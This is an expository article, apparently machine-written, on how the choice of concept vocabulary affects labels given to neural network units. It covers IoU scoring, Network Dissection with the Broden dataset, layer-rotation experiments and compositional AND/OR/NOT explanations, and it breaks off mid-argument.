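# How the labeler's vocabulary shapes the labeling of neural network features

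## How a unit gets a label, and why the choice of words matters

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. Training sets the strengths of the connections between these calculations, and nobody decides in advance what any one inner component will do. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often examine its components one at a time and describe in words what each responds to, such as dog heads or the color blue. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies networks through their internal computations.

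Labels matter because people may act on them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and seems to rely on a neuron for lung opacity. If that neuron instead responds to markings particular to one hospital, the label misleads the clinician who reads it.

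Every labeling method draws its descriptions from a concept vocabulary, which may be a fixed dictionary of annotated concepts, a list the researcher picks, or whatever descriptions a language model can write. The choice of vocabulary can determine whether a unit looks meaningless or like a clean detector of a single thing, even when its activations are the same.

### Units and what they respond to

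A unit is any single component that gets a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it broadly as any function that assigns one number to a network's input. The simplest unit is a neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the unit is usually a channel, which produces a map of how strongly a pattern appears at each position in the image. Researchers either reduce that map to one number or treat each position as a separate input.

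A unit's activation is a number, and the unit fires when that number is high. To find out what makes a unit fire, researchers run a collection of images or texts, called the probe data, through the network and record the unit's activation on each.

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if they judge that it responds to one coherent thing, and polysemantic if they judge that it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle resemblance among these but found none, since images generated to excite the neuron showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make a network hard to understand because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single connection stands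 for 25 possible relations.

A common explanation for why neurons mix meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat this as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which neurons mix meanings even though the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

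Whatever the cause, a widely used response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features out of many, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Its training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where *h* is the list of original activations, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *z* the list of feature strengths. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding, the second penalizes heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance. Each SAE feature is a unit in its own right, and many look more monosemantic than neurons do. But a feature arrives as a direction in a space of numbers, with no name attached, so somebody still has to label it. (Researchers call an SAE's stock of features its dictionary. That dictionary holds vectors, and it is a different thing from the concept vocabulary,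 which holds words.)

### The general form of a labeler

Labeling methods look very different on the surface, yet most of them fit one template, which Yan and colleagues write out formally. The ingredients are a vocabulary *V*, probe data *D* and a measure of similarity. For each word in *V*, somebody must first mark where in the probe data the word applies. Human annotators give each input a 1 or a 0; a model can estimate a probability instead. The procedure then compares these marks with the activations of the unit *u* and returns the closest match:

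$$\text{label}(u) = \underset{v \in V}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(u, v; D)$$

Researchers who also want to count interpretable units set a threshold and count a unit as interpretable only if the winning word's similarity passes it.

A common measure of similarity is intersection over union (IoU). It needs yes-or-no answers, so the researcher first picks a cut-off, such as the top 0.5 percent of the unit's activations, above which the unit counts as firing. Then

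$$\text{IoU}(u, v) = \frac{\text{inputs where } u \text{ fires and } v \text{ is present}}{\text{inputs where } u \text{ fires or } v \text{ is present (or both)}}$$

A score of 1 means the unit fires exactly where the concept is present, and 0 means they never occur together. The score drops when the unit fires without the concept or when the concept appears and the unit doesn't fire.

The procedure thus produces a label and a verdict on the unit, and both depend on *V*. The label must be a member of *V*. The verdict depends on the score of the best word in *V*, so a unit can fail simply because *V* lacks the right word.

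### One unit under three vocabularies

Take an invented unit that fires on 100 image patches, all of which show vertical rails. Of these patches, 40 come from cradles, 30 from buses and 30 from fire escapes. The probe data hold 60 cradle patches, 400 bus patches and 40 fire-escape patches, with no overlap between them, and 110 patches that show vertical rails. For "cradle", the unit and the concept coincide on 40 patches, and at least one of them is present on 100 + 60 − 40 = 120, which gives an IoU of 0.33. The other candidates work the same way:

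| Candidate label | Patches with the concept | Unit fires and concept present | Unit fires or concept present | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cradle | 60 | 40 | 120 | 0.33 |
| bus | 400 | 30 | 470 | 0.06 |
| fire escape | 40 | 30 | 110 | 0.27 |
| cradle OR fire escape | 100 | 70 | 130 | 0.54 |
| cradle OR bus OR fire escape | 500 | 100 | 500 | 0.20 |
| vertical rails | 110 | 100 | 110 | 0.91 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A researcher whose vocabulary contains only the three object names finds that the best label, "cradle", scores 0.33, and so classifies the unit as uninterpretable.

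If the researcher can join the names with OR, the best formula is "cradle OR fire escape", which scores 0.54, and the unit passes. (A label that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT is called a compositional explanation.) Cradles and fire escapes have little to do with each other, so the unit looks polysemantic. The formula leaves out buses, although they account for 30 of the unit's 100 firings, because adding them would bring in 370 bus patches where the unit doesn't fire and lower the score to 0.20.

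Adding "vertical rails" to the list gives a score of 0.91 and a monosemantic unit. The network, images and activations are the same in all three cases.

The threshold also matters, but only for deciding whether a unit counts as a detector, not for choosing its label. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. They compare pixels rather than patches, so the figure does not carry over directly, but with a threshold that low, the rail unit would count as a cradle detector using the object names alone. That is arguably worse than failing, because researchers are more likely to re-examine a unit marked "uninterpretable" than one labeled "cradle".

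On fixed probe data, adding words to *V* can raise a unit's top score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because the old candidates are still available. A verdict of "uninterpretable" is therefore always provisional, since a longer list might contain a word that fits. A unit that passes will still pass with a longer list, but its label may change, and so may the answer to whether it does one thing or two.

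Longer lists do carry a cost, since with more candidates the odds improve that one of them matches well by luck. Yan and colleagues put a limit on this, for a finite vocabulary and probe inputs drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the winning word's true similarity (what unlimited data would show) falls at most 2*r* short of that of the best word in *V*. When the similarity measure is plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and concept agree,

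$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|V|/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

With 10,000 probe inputs and 95 percent confidence, *r* is about 0.023 for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 0.030 for a million, so chance is a modest concern on this measure. The more important limitation is that the result compares the winner only with the best word in *V*. More probe data bring the winner closer to that best word but don't help when a better word is missing from the list. The researcher with three object names would still get "cradle" with a million patches in the same proportions.

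### Words missing from the list

Real vocabularies have such gaps. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept absent from Broden, their collection of annotated images, even if people know the concept well. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) found a real counterpart to the rail unit in an image network, using Broden annotations that did not include vertical rails.

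Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, tested what happens when the correct class is missing, using a unit whose meaning they already knew. They trained a small network to sort images into ten classes, including trucks and automobiles, and examined the output unit for trucks. On the full set of test images, the truck class explained 61 percent of the variance in the unit's activation. When they removed trucks from both the test images and the list of classes, the best match became "automobile", which explained 30 percent. This fit was weaker but statistically significant, and a researcher with no other information could easily have reported an automobile unit. Because the images changed along with the list of classes, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the words. Neuroscientists face the same limit when they test brain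 cells only on variables they chose. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, point out that some cells that look selective for one thing may respond to a mix of things but not have been tested widely enough to show it.

One remedy is to let the user choose the concepts, as *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does. A segmentation model, which outlines the regions of an image that match a given word, then marks where each concept appears, so the vocabulary is no longer limited to what annotators have already labeled. But someone still has to think of the concepts, and some are hard to think of. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse, blurry patterns on the other. These units seem to help the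 network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not anticipated such a feature, and named the units high-low frequency detectors only after studying them. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may also use concepts with no natural human description, which no list of ordinary words would cover.

### Broad words and narrow words

A vocabulary can also cover a unit's inputs at the wrong granularity. Granularity is how broad or narrow a concept is, as with animal, dog and terrier. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give the example of a unit that fires for both cats and dogs, which may count as monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. Similarly, Olah and colleagues listed three meanings for the neuron that responds to cats and cars, but it has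 only two if cat faces and cat legs both count as "cat".

"Mammal" covers both cats and dogs with one concept, but it can be too broad a label for the cat-and-dog unit. If the probe data also contain horses and the unit does not fire on them, the IoU for "mammal" falls. Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example with six probe images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" gets a perfect IoU of 1, ahead of "dog" at 0.67, "animal" at 0.5 and "cat" at 0.33. If the vocabulary lacks "pet", the highest-scoring label is "dog", which is too narrow, and if it also lacks "dog", the highest-scoring label is "animal", which is too broad.

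If the labeler can also use OR, the formula "dog OR cat" gets a perfect 1 too, because it picks out the same three images as "pet". The two labels have the same IoU, but "pet" reads as a single meaning and "dog OR cat" as a pair. Even a perfect IoU therefore doesn't show whether the unit does one thing or two.

People use their judgment to decide whether the different things a neuron fires for share a meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron faceted if they do and polysemantic if they don't. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while one that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The authors concede that the distinction is subjective for now, because nobody has precisely defined what counts as sharing a meaning. Until someone does, labelers may well rely by default on whether English has a word for the whole group, as it does for knives,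 forks and spoons but not for dice and poetry.

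## A fixed dictionary of concepts: Network Dissection

Network Dissection labels the channels of an image network by comparing them with one fixed collection of annotated concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017), and Zhou and colleagues extended its experiments in a longer account. Researchers still use parts of the method. For example, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the same score with the same cut-off of 0.04. Because the vocabulary is fixed, researchers can compare units and whole networks using the same concepts, although those concepts may suit one network better than another.

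### The Broden dataset

Broden (short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) merges five earlier collections of annotated images and adds color names.

| Category | Average samples per class | Number of classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| scenes | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| parts | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| textures | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
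| materials | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| colors | 59,250 | 11 | a program |

Bau and colleagues report 1,197 classes in total, but the six counts add up to 1,376. They do not explain the gap. Perhaps some words are counted in two categories, as an object and as a part of something else.

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common color names.

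The five collections name things differently, so Network Dissection merged classes that share a synonym, until every class corresponded to an English word. It ignored 29 very general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", presumably because a word that broad would have merged classes with little in common. It also dropped words for position, such as "left" and "top", and any class with fewer than 10 samples. A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" therefore has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black".

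These choices limit what a unit can be found to detect. A unit that fires on every left leg and on nothing else can score only about 0.5 for "leg", because the right legs count as misses. Bau and colleagues warn that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". Zhou and colleagues note that it can miss units that respond to something hard to name, such as the corner of a room, or to something narrower than any Broden word. A unit that responds to the leg of a wooden stool, for example, would get a low IoU for "chair".

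### From activation map to label

The procedure needs no training. For each unit, it runs as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the level that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image, interpolating between the original positions, and mark the pixels where the activation reaches that level.
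4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels of each concept in Broden.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Several units in a layer can get the same label, so Bau and colleagues measure the interpretability of a whole layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector. They call this count the number of unique detectors.

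To compute the IoU in step 4, the method sums pixels across all images that have at least one label from the concept's category, then divides. A texture word is therefore scored on images with texture labels and an object word on images with object labels, but the method compares both scores when choosing a unit's label.

Step 5 keeps only the highest-scoring concept, even if a unit passes the cut-off for several. The researchers illustrate one unit that fires on both horses and dogs, and another that fires on both jets and white ellipsoids. A single Broden label omits one of the two things each unit detects.

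The 0.5 percent in step 2 also affects the labels. Suppose a unit fires on a share *a* of the pixels and a concept covers a share *p*. Their overlap is at most the smaller share, and their combined area is at least the larger one, so

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a,p)}{\max(a,p)}$$

When *a* is 0.005, a color that covers 10 percent of all pixels cannot score above 0.05, however closely the unit follows it. A color that covers more than 12.5 percent cannot reach 0.04. If the unit may fire on 4 percent of the pixels instead, the first color's maximum score rises to 0.4.

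Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the share from 0.25 to 4 percent. With larger shares, more units got general labels such as colors and textures. A unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses were both labeled as detectors of brown. With shares below 0.5 percent, the method found fewer objects. The researchers chose 0.5 percent to bring out specific concepts, which partly explains why their results contain so many object labels.

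### What people saw in the same units

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human descriptions. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained on the Places205 image collection to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In earlier work, three people looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote short phrases describing them. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters agreed that the chosen phrase fitted.

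For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted, and a phrase from either a person or Network Dissection. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions, without knowing where it came from.

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Approval of human labels | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
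| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method came closest to human performance in conv5, where units tend to respond to objects and their parts. In that layer, it did slightly better than people on scene units (86 percent against 81) but much worse on texture units (39 percent against 96).

The gap is widest in conv1, and Bau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary. Broden's colors and textures matched only a minority of the units well, whereas people could write whatever they liked. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a competing labeler, describes Network Dissection as good at low-level concepts but unable to handle concepts missing from its dataset. The conv1 ratings fit the claim about missing concepts better than the claim about low-level ones.

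The comparison somewhat favors people because it included only units for which raters had already accepted a human phrase. It therefore excluded any unit with a good Broden word but a poor human description.

In one of the disagreements, the method's label for a conv4 unit was "crosswalk", while people wrote "horizontal lines". The method's label names an object that shows the pattern people described, much as "cradle" was the best object name for the invented unit that responds to vertical rails.

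The reverse happened with another conv4 unit, which people labeled "windows" and the method labeled "chequered". The scoring rule might explain this. When the unit fires on something other than a window in a street scene, its score for "windows" falls, but its score for "chequered" doesn't, because that score comes only from images with texture labels. A missing word probably isn't the cause, since ADE has a label for windows.

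### Rotating a layer

A dictionary of more than a thousand words might contain a label that fits almost any pattern of activity. Earlier researchers had also reported that random mixtures of units look as meaningful as individual units. If so, labeling individual units with concepts would make little sense.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. At each position in an image, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A rotation replaces the axes with new ones but keeps all distances between points.

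Take just two units, one whose activation *l* is high for lamps and one whose activation *g* is high for grass. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the two new units have the activations

$$\frac{l+g}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{g-l}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first unit now fires for both lamps and grass, so it matches neither word well. But the layer has lost no information, since rotating back recovers *l* and *g*. The same holds for 256 units. If the rest of the network undoes the rotation first, its output does not change.

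After a random rotation, the layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. The number fell less with smaller rotations. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

To check whether a network can also learn from rotated activations, they froze the lower layers of a scene-trained AlexNet and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it.

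The words, images, cut-offs and counting rule were the same before and after the rotation. If the method could find a label for any pattern, the rotated units would have matched about as many concepts as the originals. The drop therefore reflects the network itself, in which training had left Broden's concepts closer to single units than to random mixtures of them. The rotated units still matched a fifth as many concepts as the originals, which gives a rough idea of how many concepts the method matches to arbitrary directions.

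The experiment tests only how well the units match Broden's concepts, however, and other vocabularies could give different results. A list that had "lamp or grass" as a single concept, with no separate entries for lamps and grass, would make the first rotated unit look clean and the original lamp unit look like a poor match. In principle, somebody could write such a list for any rotation. The match with Broden is still informative, because Broden comes from existing datasets and nobody designed it around AlexNet's units.

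In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) provide evidence against the idea that Broden's words favor the original axes of any network. They repeated the test on ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, and the number of interpretable units again fell with rotation.

They then trained a version without the ReLU step at the end of each block of layers. ReLU sets negative activations to zero in each unit separately, which gives the original axes a special role in the network. Without this final step, rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable units. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step, rotation increased the number.

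The drop appears in one network but not in another when the words are the same, so the words alone cannot explain it. This conclusion calls for caution, because the networks without ReLU matched far fewer concepts to begin with, which left less room for a drop, and because Godfrey and colleagues also used Broden, so they did not test a different list.

A network's own axes are not the best available, even for Broden's words. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched for better axes without using labels. They reasoned that a patch showing a car does not also show a plane or the sky, so only a few concept detectors should fire on it. They looked for a rotation with that property, then labeled the new directions with Network Dissection. The rotated layers scored as more interpretable than the originals.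 So the fact that single units beat random directions is weak support for treating them as the natural place to look for concepts.

### Ranking networks by their detectors

Zhou and colleagues also ranked networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognize scenes on the Places collections had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognize objects on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that detecting objects helps a network recognize scenes, because scenes consist of several objects.

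The ranking of designs depends partly on how one counts detectors. VGG ranks first in unique detectors per unit. The researchers acknowledge that the plain count may favor large networks. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the network gained many unique detectors, but its accuracy hardly changed.

The finding about scenes has a different problem, because Broden itself is weighted toward scenes. ADE, a collection of annotated scenes, supplies all of Broden's scene classes and many of its objects and parts. Scene names make up about a third of the 1,376 entries, and they can account for an even larger share of the matches. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* reports 269 detected concepts in one ResNet18, including 165 scenes and 66 objects.

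A network trained on Places has learned from pictures and categories similar to Broden's, so its units may be more likely to have a matching word in Broden. An ImageNet network may draw distinctions that Broden has no words for. When Zhou and colleagues trained a scene network further on ImageNet, several of its units turned into dog detectors. If each of these responds to a different breed but Broden's best word for all of them is "dog", they count as only one unique detector.

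Holding the vocabulary fixed solved this problem in the rotation experiment because both sets of units carried the same information. But two networks trained on different pictures have learned different things, so a fixed vocabulary can still cover what one has learned better than what the other has.

No published work appears to test this explanation, for example by repeating the ranking with words and images from photographs of single objects. The bias is therefore inferred from Broden's contents, and nobody has measured its size.

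In some of Zhou and colleagues' object recognition tests, the activations of a ResNet trained on ImageNet gave the best accuracy, although that network had fewer unique object detectors than the version trained on Places. The ImageNet network may have useful units that match no label in Broden. The researchers suggest instead that accuracy depends on how well the detected concepts suit the new task.

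Comparisons within one category of words seem safer. For example, a network trained to add color to gray pictures developed almost no color detectors. This is more likely due to the gray training images than to a gap in the vocabulary, since Broden's color names matched units in other networks of the same design.

### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) calls the cut-off "surprisingly low" and points out that Bau and colleagues give no reason for it. Even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In ResNet, the highest-ranked design, a small fraction of the units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, though as many as 37 units match "airplane".

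Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels and the concept also covers 1,000. They need to share only 77 pixels to reach an IoU of 0.04, because 77/(2,000 − 77) is 0.04, so more than nine-tenths of the unit's firing can fall outside the concept. An IoU of 0.30 corresponds to 462 shared pixels, which is more than 30% of the unit's pixels but still less than half.

The cut-off is still well above chance. If a unit and a concept each covered 0.5 percent of the pixels and were unrelated, their expected IoU would be about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. The best match among a thousand words would score higher by luck, but *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) also found that randomly chosen labels get very poor IoU scores.

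Bau and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-rays, likewise treats the comparison between models as more important than the number of detectors in any one model.

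A stable order supports the rankings as far as the cut-off is concerned, but it doesn't show whether a particular "bus detector" detects buses. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used labeled photographs from ImageNet to examine the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did.

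Gale and colleagues then looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most. An earlier standard for object detectors required more than 75 percent of these images to show the same kind of object. None of the three units met this standard, and one scored zero.

 

These photographs differ from Broden's, and that difference alone can change what a unit appears to represent. Gale and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the label "object detector" is unjustified.

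### A segmentation model in place of annotators

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced human-annotated probe data with a segmentation model trained on ADE20K scenes, which marks where each concept appears in any image. This let them label units using new photographs and pictures made by an image generator, for which no human annotations exist.

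The new vocabulary has 1,825 concepts by the researchers' count, although the categories they list add up to 1,823 (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colors). It leaves out scenes and textures, so "chequered" is no longer a possible label. The researchers restored position, which Broden had discarded, by splitting each object class into top, bottom, left and right halves. These halves would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

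They counted each unit as firing on 1 percent of positions instead of 0.5 percent, and kept the cut-off of 0.04. In the 512-unit last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, they found matches for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Because the words, the images and the firing level all changed, comparing these numbers with the 2017 results would not isolate the effect of the vocabulary.

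The segmentation model also makes mistakes, with an average IoU of 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. A unit that tracked an object perfectly could therefore score lower because the model misses the object in some places. A unit could also score higher by making the same errors as the model, which is plausible when both have learned from photographs of scenes.

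A unit with a low IoU can still detect its concept fairly well. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, although the network was trained only on scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. A simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, the average of its success rates on airplanes and on other images.

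Airplanes are rare in ImageNet, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds next to 0.09. If the unit is right 85.6 percent of the time on both groups and all classes are equally large, it fires on about 1.7 classes' worth of airplane images and 144 classes' worth of other images. Only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold would show an airplane. Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in a unit that responds to monarch butterflies. Its balanced accuracy works out at 91 percent, yet more than 99 percent of the images above its best threshold showed something else. They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a matter of terminology.

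## Combining dictionary words with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit a single word, even when the unit fires on both horses and dogs. Mu and Andreas removed this limit by letting the labeler join Broden's words into formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Formulas fit the units more closely than single words, but they are harder to interpret. If a unit's label lists several things, the unit may respond to each of them, or it may respond to one thing they share that Broden has no word for.

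### How the search works

A formula picks out pixels in the same way as a word. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either annotation, "water AND blue" covers those with both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water that isn't blue. The labeler can therefore compute an IoU for a formula too.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 of Broden's concepts. These give about 12 billion formulas of three words, counting different orders separately, which is too many to score one by one. The labeler uses beam search instead, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step:

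1. Score every single word and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every word in the vocabulary with OR, AND and AND NOT, which gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length *N*, then return the best formula.

With *N* = 1, the search ends after the first step and the method is the same as Network Dissection.

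Mu and Andreas labeled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single words and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten words, and longer formulas added little. For example, the best single word for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-word formula, with an IoU of 0.17, joins eight sports venues, including tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit responds to sports fields in general, apart from football fields.

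Formulas also increase the number of units that count as interpretable. Among the first 40 units, whose labels the paper lists, 26 pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 with a single word and 38 pass with up to three words.

Labels also become more distinctive. With single words, 15 units share the label "pool table", and only 42 percent of the labels belong to one unit alone, compared with 97 percent when labels have three words. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are more specialized than single words suggest. But with billions of possible formulas, two similar units will rarely get exactly the same one. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different labels.

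### The vertical-rails unit

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand to find out whether each formula described one thing or several. They judged 88 (69 percent) meaningful and the other 40 (31 percent) polysemantic.

| Verdict | Units | Share of the 128 | Example of a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pattern, related words | 50 | 39% | sink OR toilet OR bathtub |
| one pattern, unrelated words | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
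| a narrower version of a Broden concept | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| polysemantic | 40 | 31% | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

When Mu and Andreas looked at the image regions where one unit fires, they saw vertical rails in all of them, although the unit's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", makes it look clearly polysemantic. Broden has no annotation for vertical rails, so the search approximated the pattern with objects that tend to have them. Mu and Andreas supplied the label "vertical rails" themselves and counted the unit as meaningful.

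They did the same for all 28 units in that row. A reader with only the formulas would probably call those units polysemantic too, raising the polysemantic share from 31 to 53 percent. More than a fifth of the verdicts therefore depend on a person recognizing a pattern that the vocabulary had no term for.

Broden has much the same gap for the sports-field unit, since no single word in it fits the unit well. The unit's label looks more coherent than one containing "cradle" and "fire escape" only because "tennis court" and "baseball field" are obviously related. This difference is in the words, and the network may represent both patterns equally simply.

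When judging by the pictures, it's hard to say when a set of images has nothing in common, because the descriptions can be very loose. Mu and Andreas describe one unit as responding to "dome-like things" (cockpit OR wave OR viaduct) and another to "debris" (slum OR toilet OR pantry). They report no measure of how well different judges agreed.

A formula's words can also look more coherent than the unit's images. Unit 4 has the formula "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom", which suggests grand interiors, but the researchers saw columns in some images and chandeliers in others and judged the unit polysemantic.

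Even a word in the vocabulary can be left out of the label. The best single-word label for unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045, but the best three-word label is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.058. Mu and Andreas still describe the unit as responding to red things. "Red" is probably left out because color words have the same disadvantage here as in Network Dissection.

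Nobody appears to have annotated vertical rails and measured the IoU, so the rail interpretation is based on inspection. When Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a street photograph, the network's prediction changed to "fire escape" at some sizes and positions. This could happen if the unit detects rails, but also if it responds separately to cradles and fire escapes. A better test would use objects that have vertical rails but aren't in the formula, such as radiators or prison bars.

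### From 31 to 85 percent polysemantic

Mu and Andreas labeled only the strongest 0.5 percent of each unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that this gives a partial view of what a unit does. Their method sorts a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and finds a separate formula for each. In unit 455, all the ranges relate to streets, in increasingly specific settings as activation rises. In unit 368, different ranges match windmills, closets and amusement parks.

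The researchers also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, and they judged about 85 percent polysemantic.

| | Mu and Andreas | La Rosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic units | 31% | about 85% |
| Activations with a label | strongest 0.5 percent | all nonzero activations |
| Labels per unit | one | five |
| Maximum formula length | 10 | 3 |
| What a unit needs to avoid the verdict | the concepts in its label are related | the concepts in all five labels are related |
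| Network | ResNet-18, last convolutional layer | the same |
| Source of the words | annotations of ADE scenes | the same |

The network and the source of the words stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference, but the stricter rule could explain much of it. If each of a unit's five labels independently had a 69 percent chance of looking coherent, all five would look coherent in only 16 percent of units (0.69⁵), and the other 84 percent would count as polysemantic. Real activation ranges are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how large a gap the rule alone can produce.

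Another difficulty is that weak ranges often get vague labels. When La Rosa and colleagues ran their method on untrained networks, every range got a vague label such as "black OR blue OR grey". They call these default labels, because the search returns them when activations are random. In the trained ResNet-18, the weakest range had a default label in 93 percent of units, the second weakest in 37 percent, and the two strongest in none.

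Only about 7 percent of units therefore had a specific label in their weakest range, yet about 15 percent passed as coherent across all five ranges. The judges must have excused some default labels or treated them as related to the rest, and the paper doesn't explain which. The researchers call the judgment subjective and the numbers only an indication.

### Why longer formulas score higher

Raising the maximum formula length, like adding words to the list, can never lower the best possible score. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, write that with no limit on length, the maximum IoU would converge to 1. (In practice the ceiling may be lower, because no formula can separate two pixels with identical annotations.) The rise in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that units respond to combinations of concepts.

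It helps to work out when an extra word pays off. Suppose a formula and a unit overlap on *I* pixels and together cover *U*. Adding a word with OR brings in *h* new pixels where the unit fires and *m* where it doesn't. The *h* pixels were already part of *U*, so the score becomes

$$\frac{I+h}{U+m}, \quad \text{which is higher than } \frac{I}{U} \text{ whenever } \frac{h}{m} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At an IoU of 0.059, a word improves the score if it adds more than one hit for every 17 misses, so up to about 94 percent of the pixels it adds can be misses.

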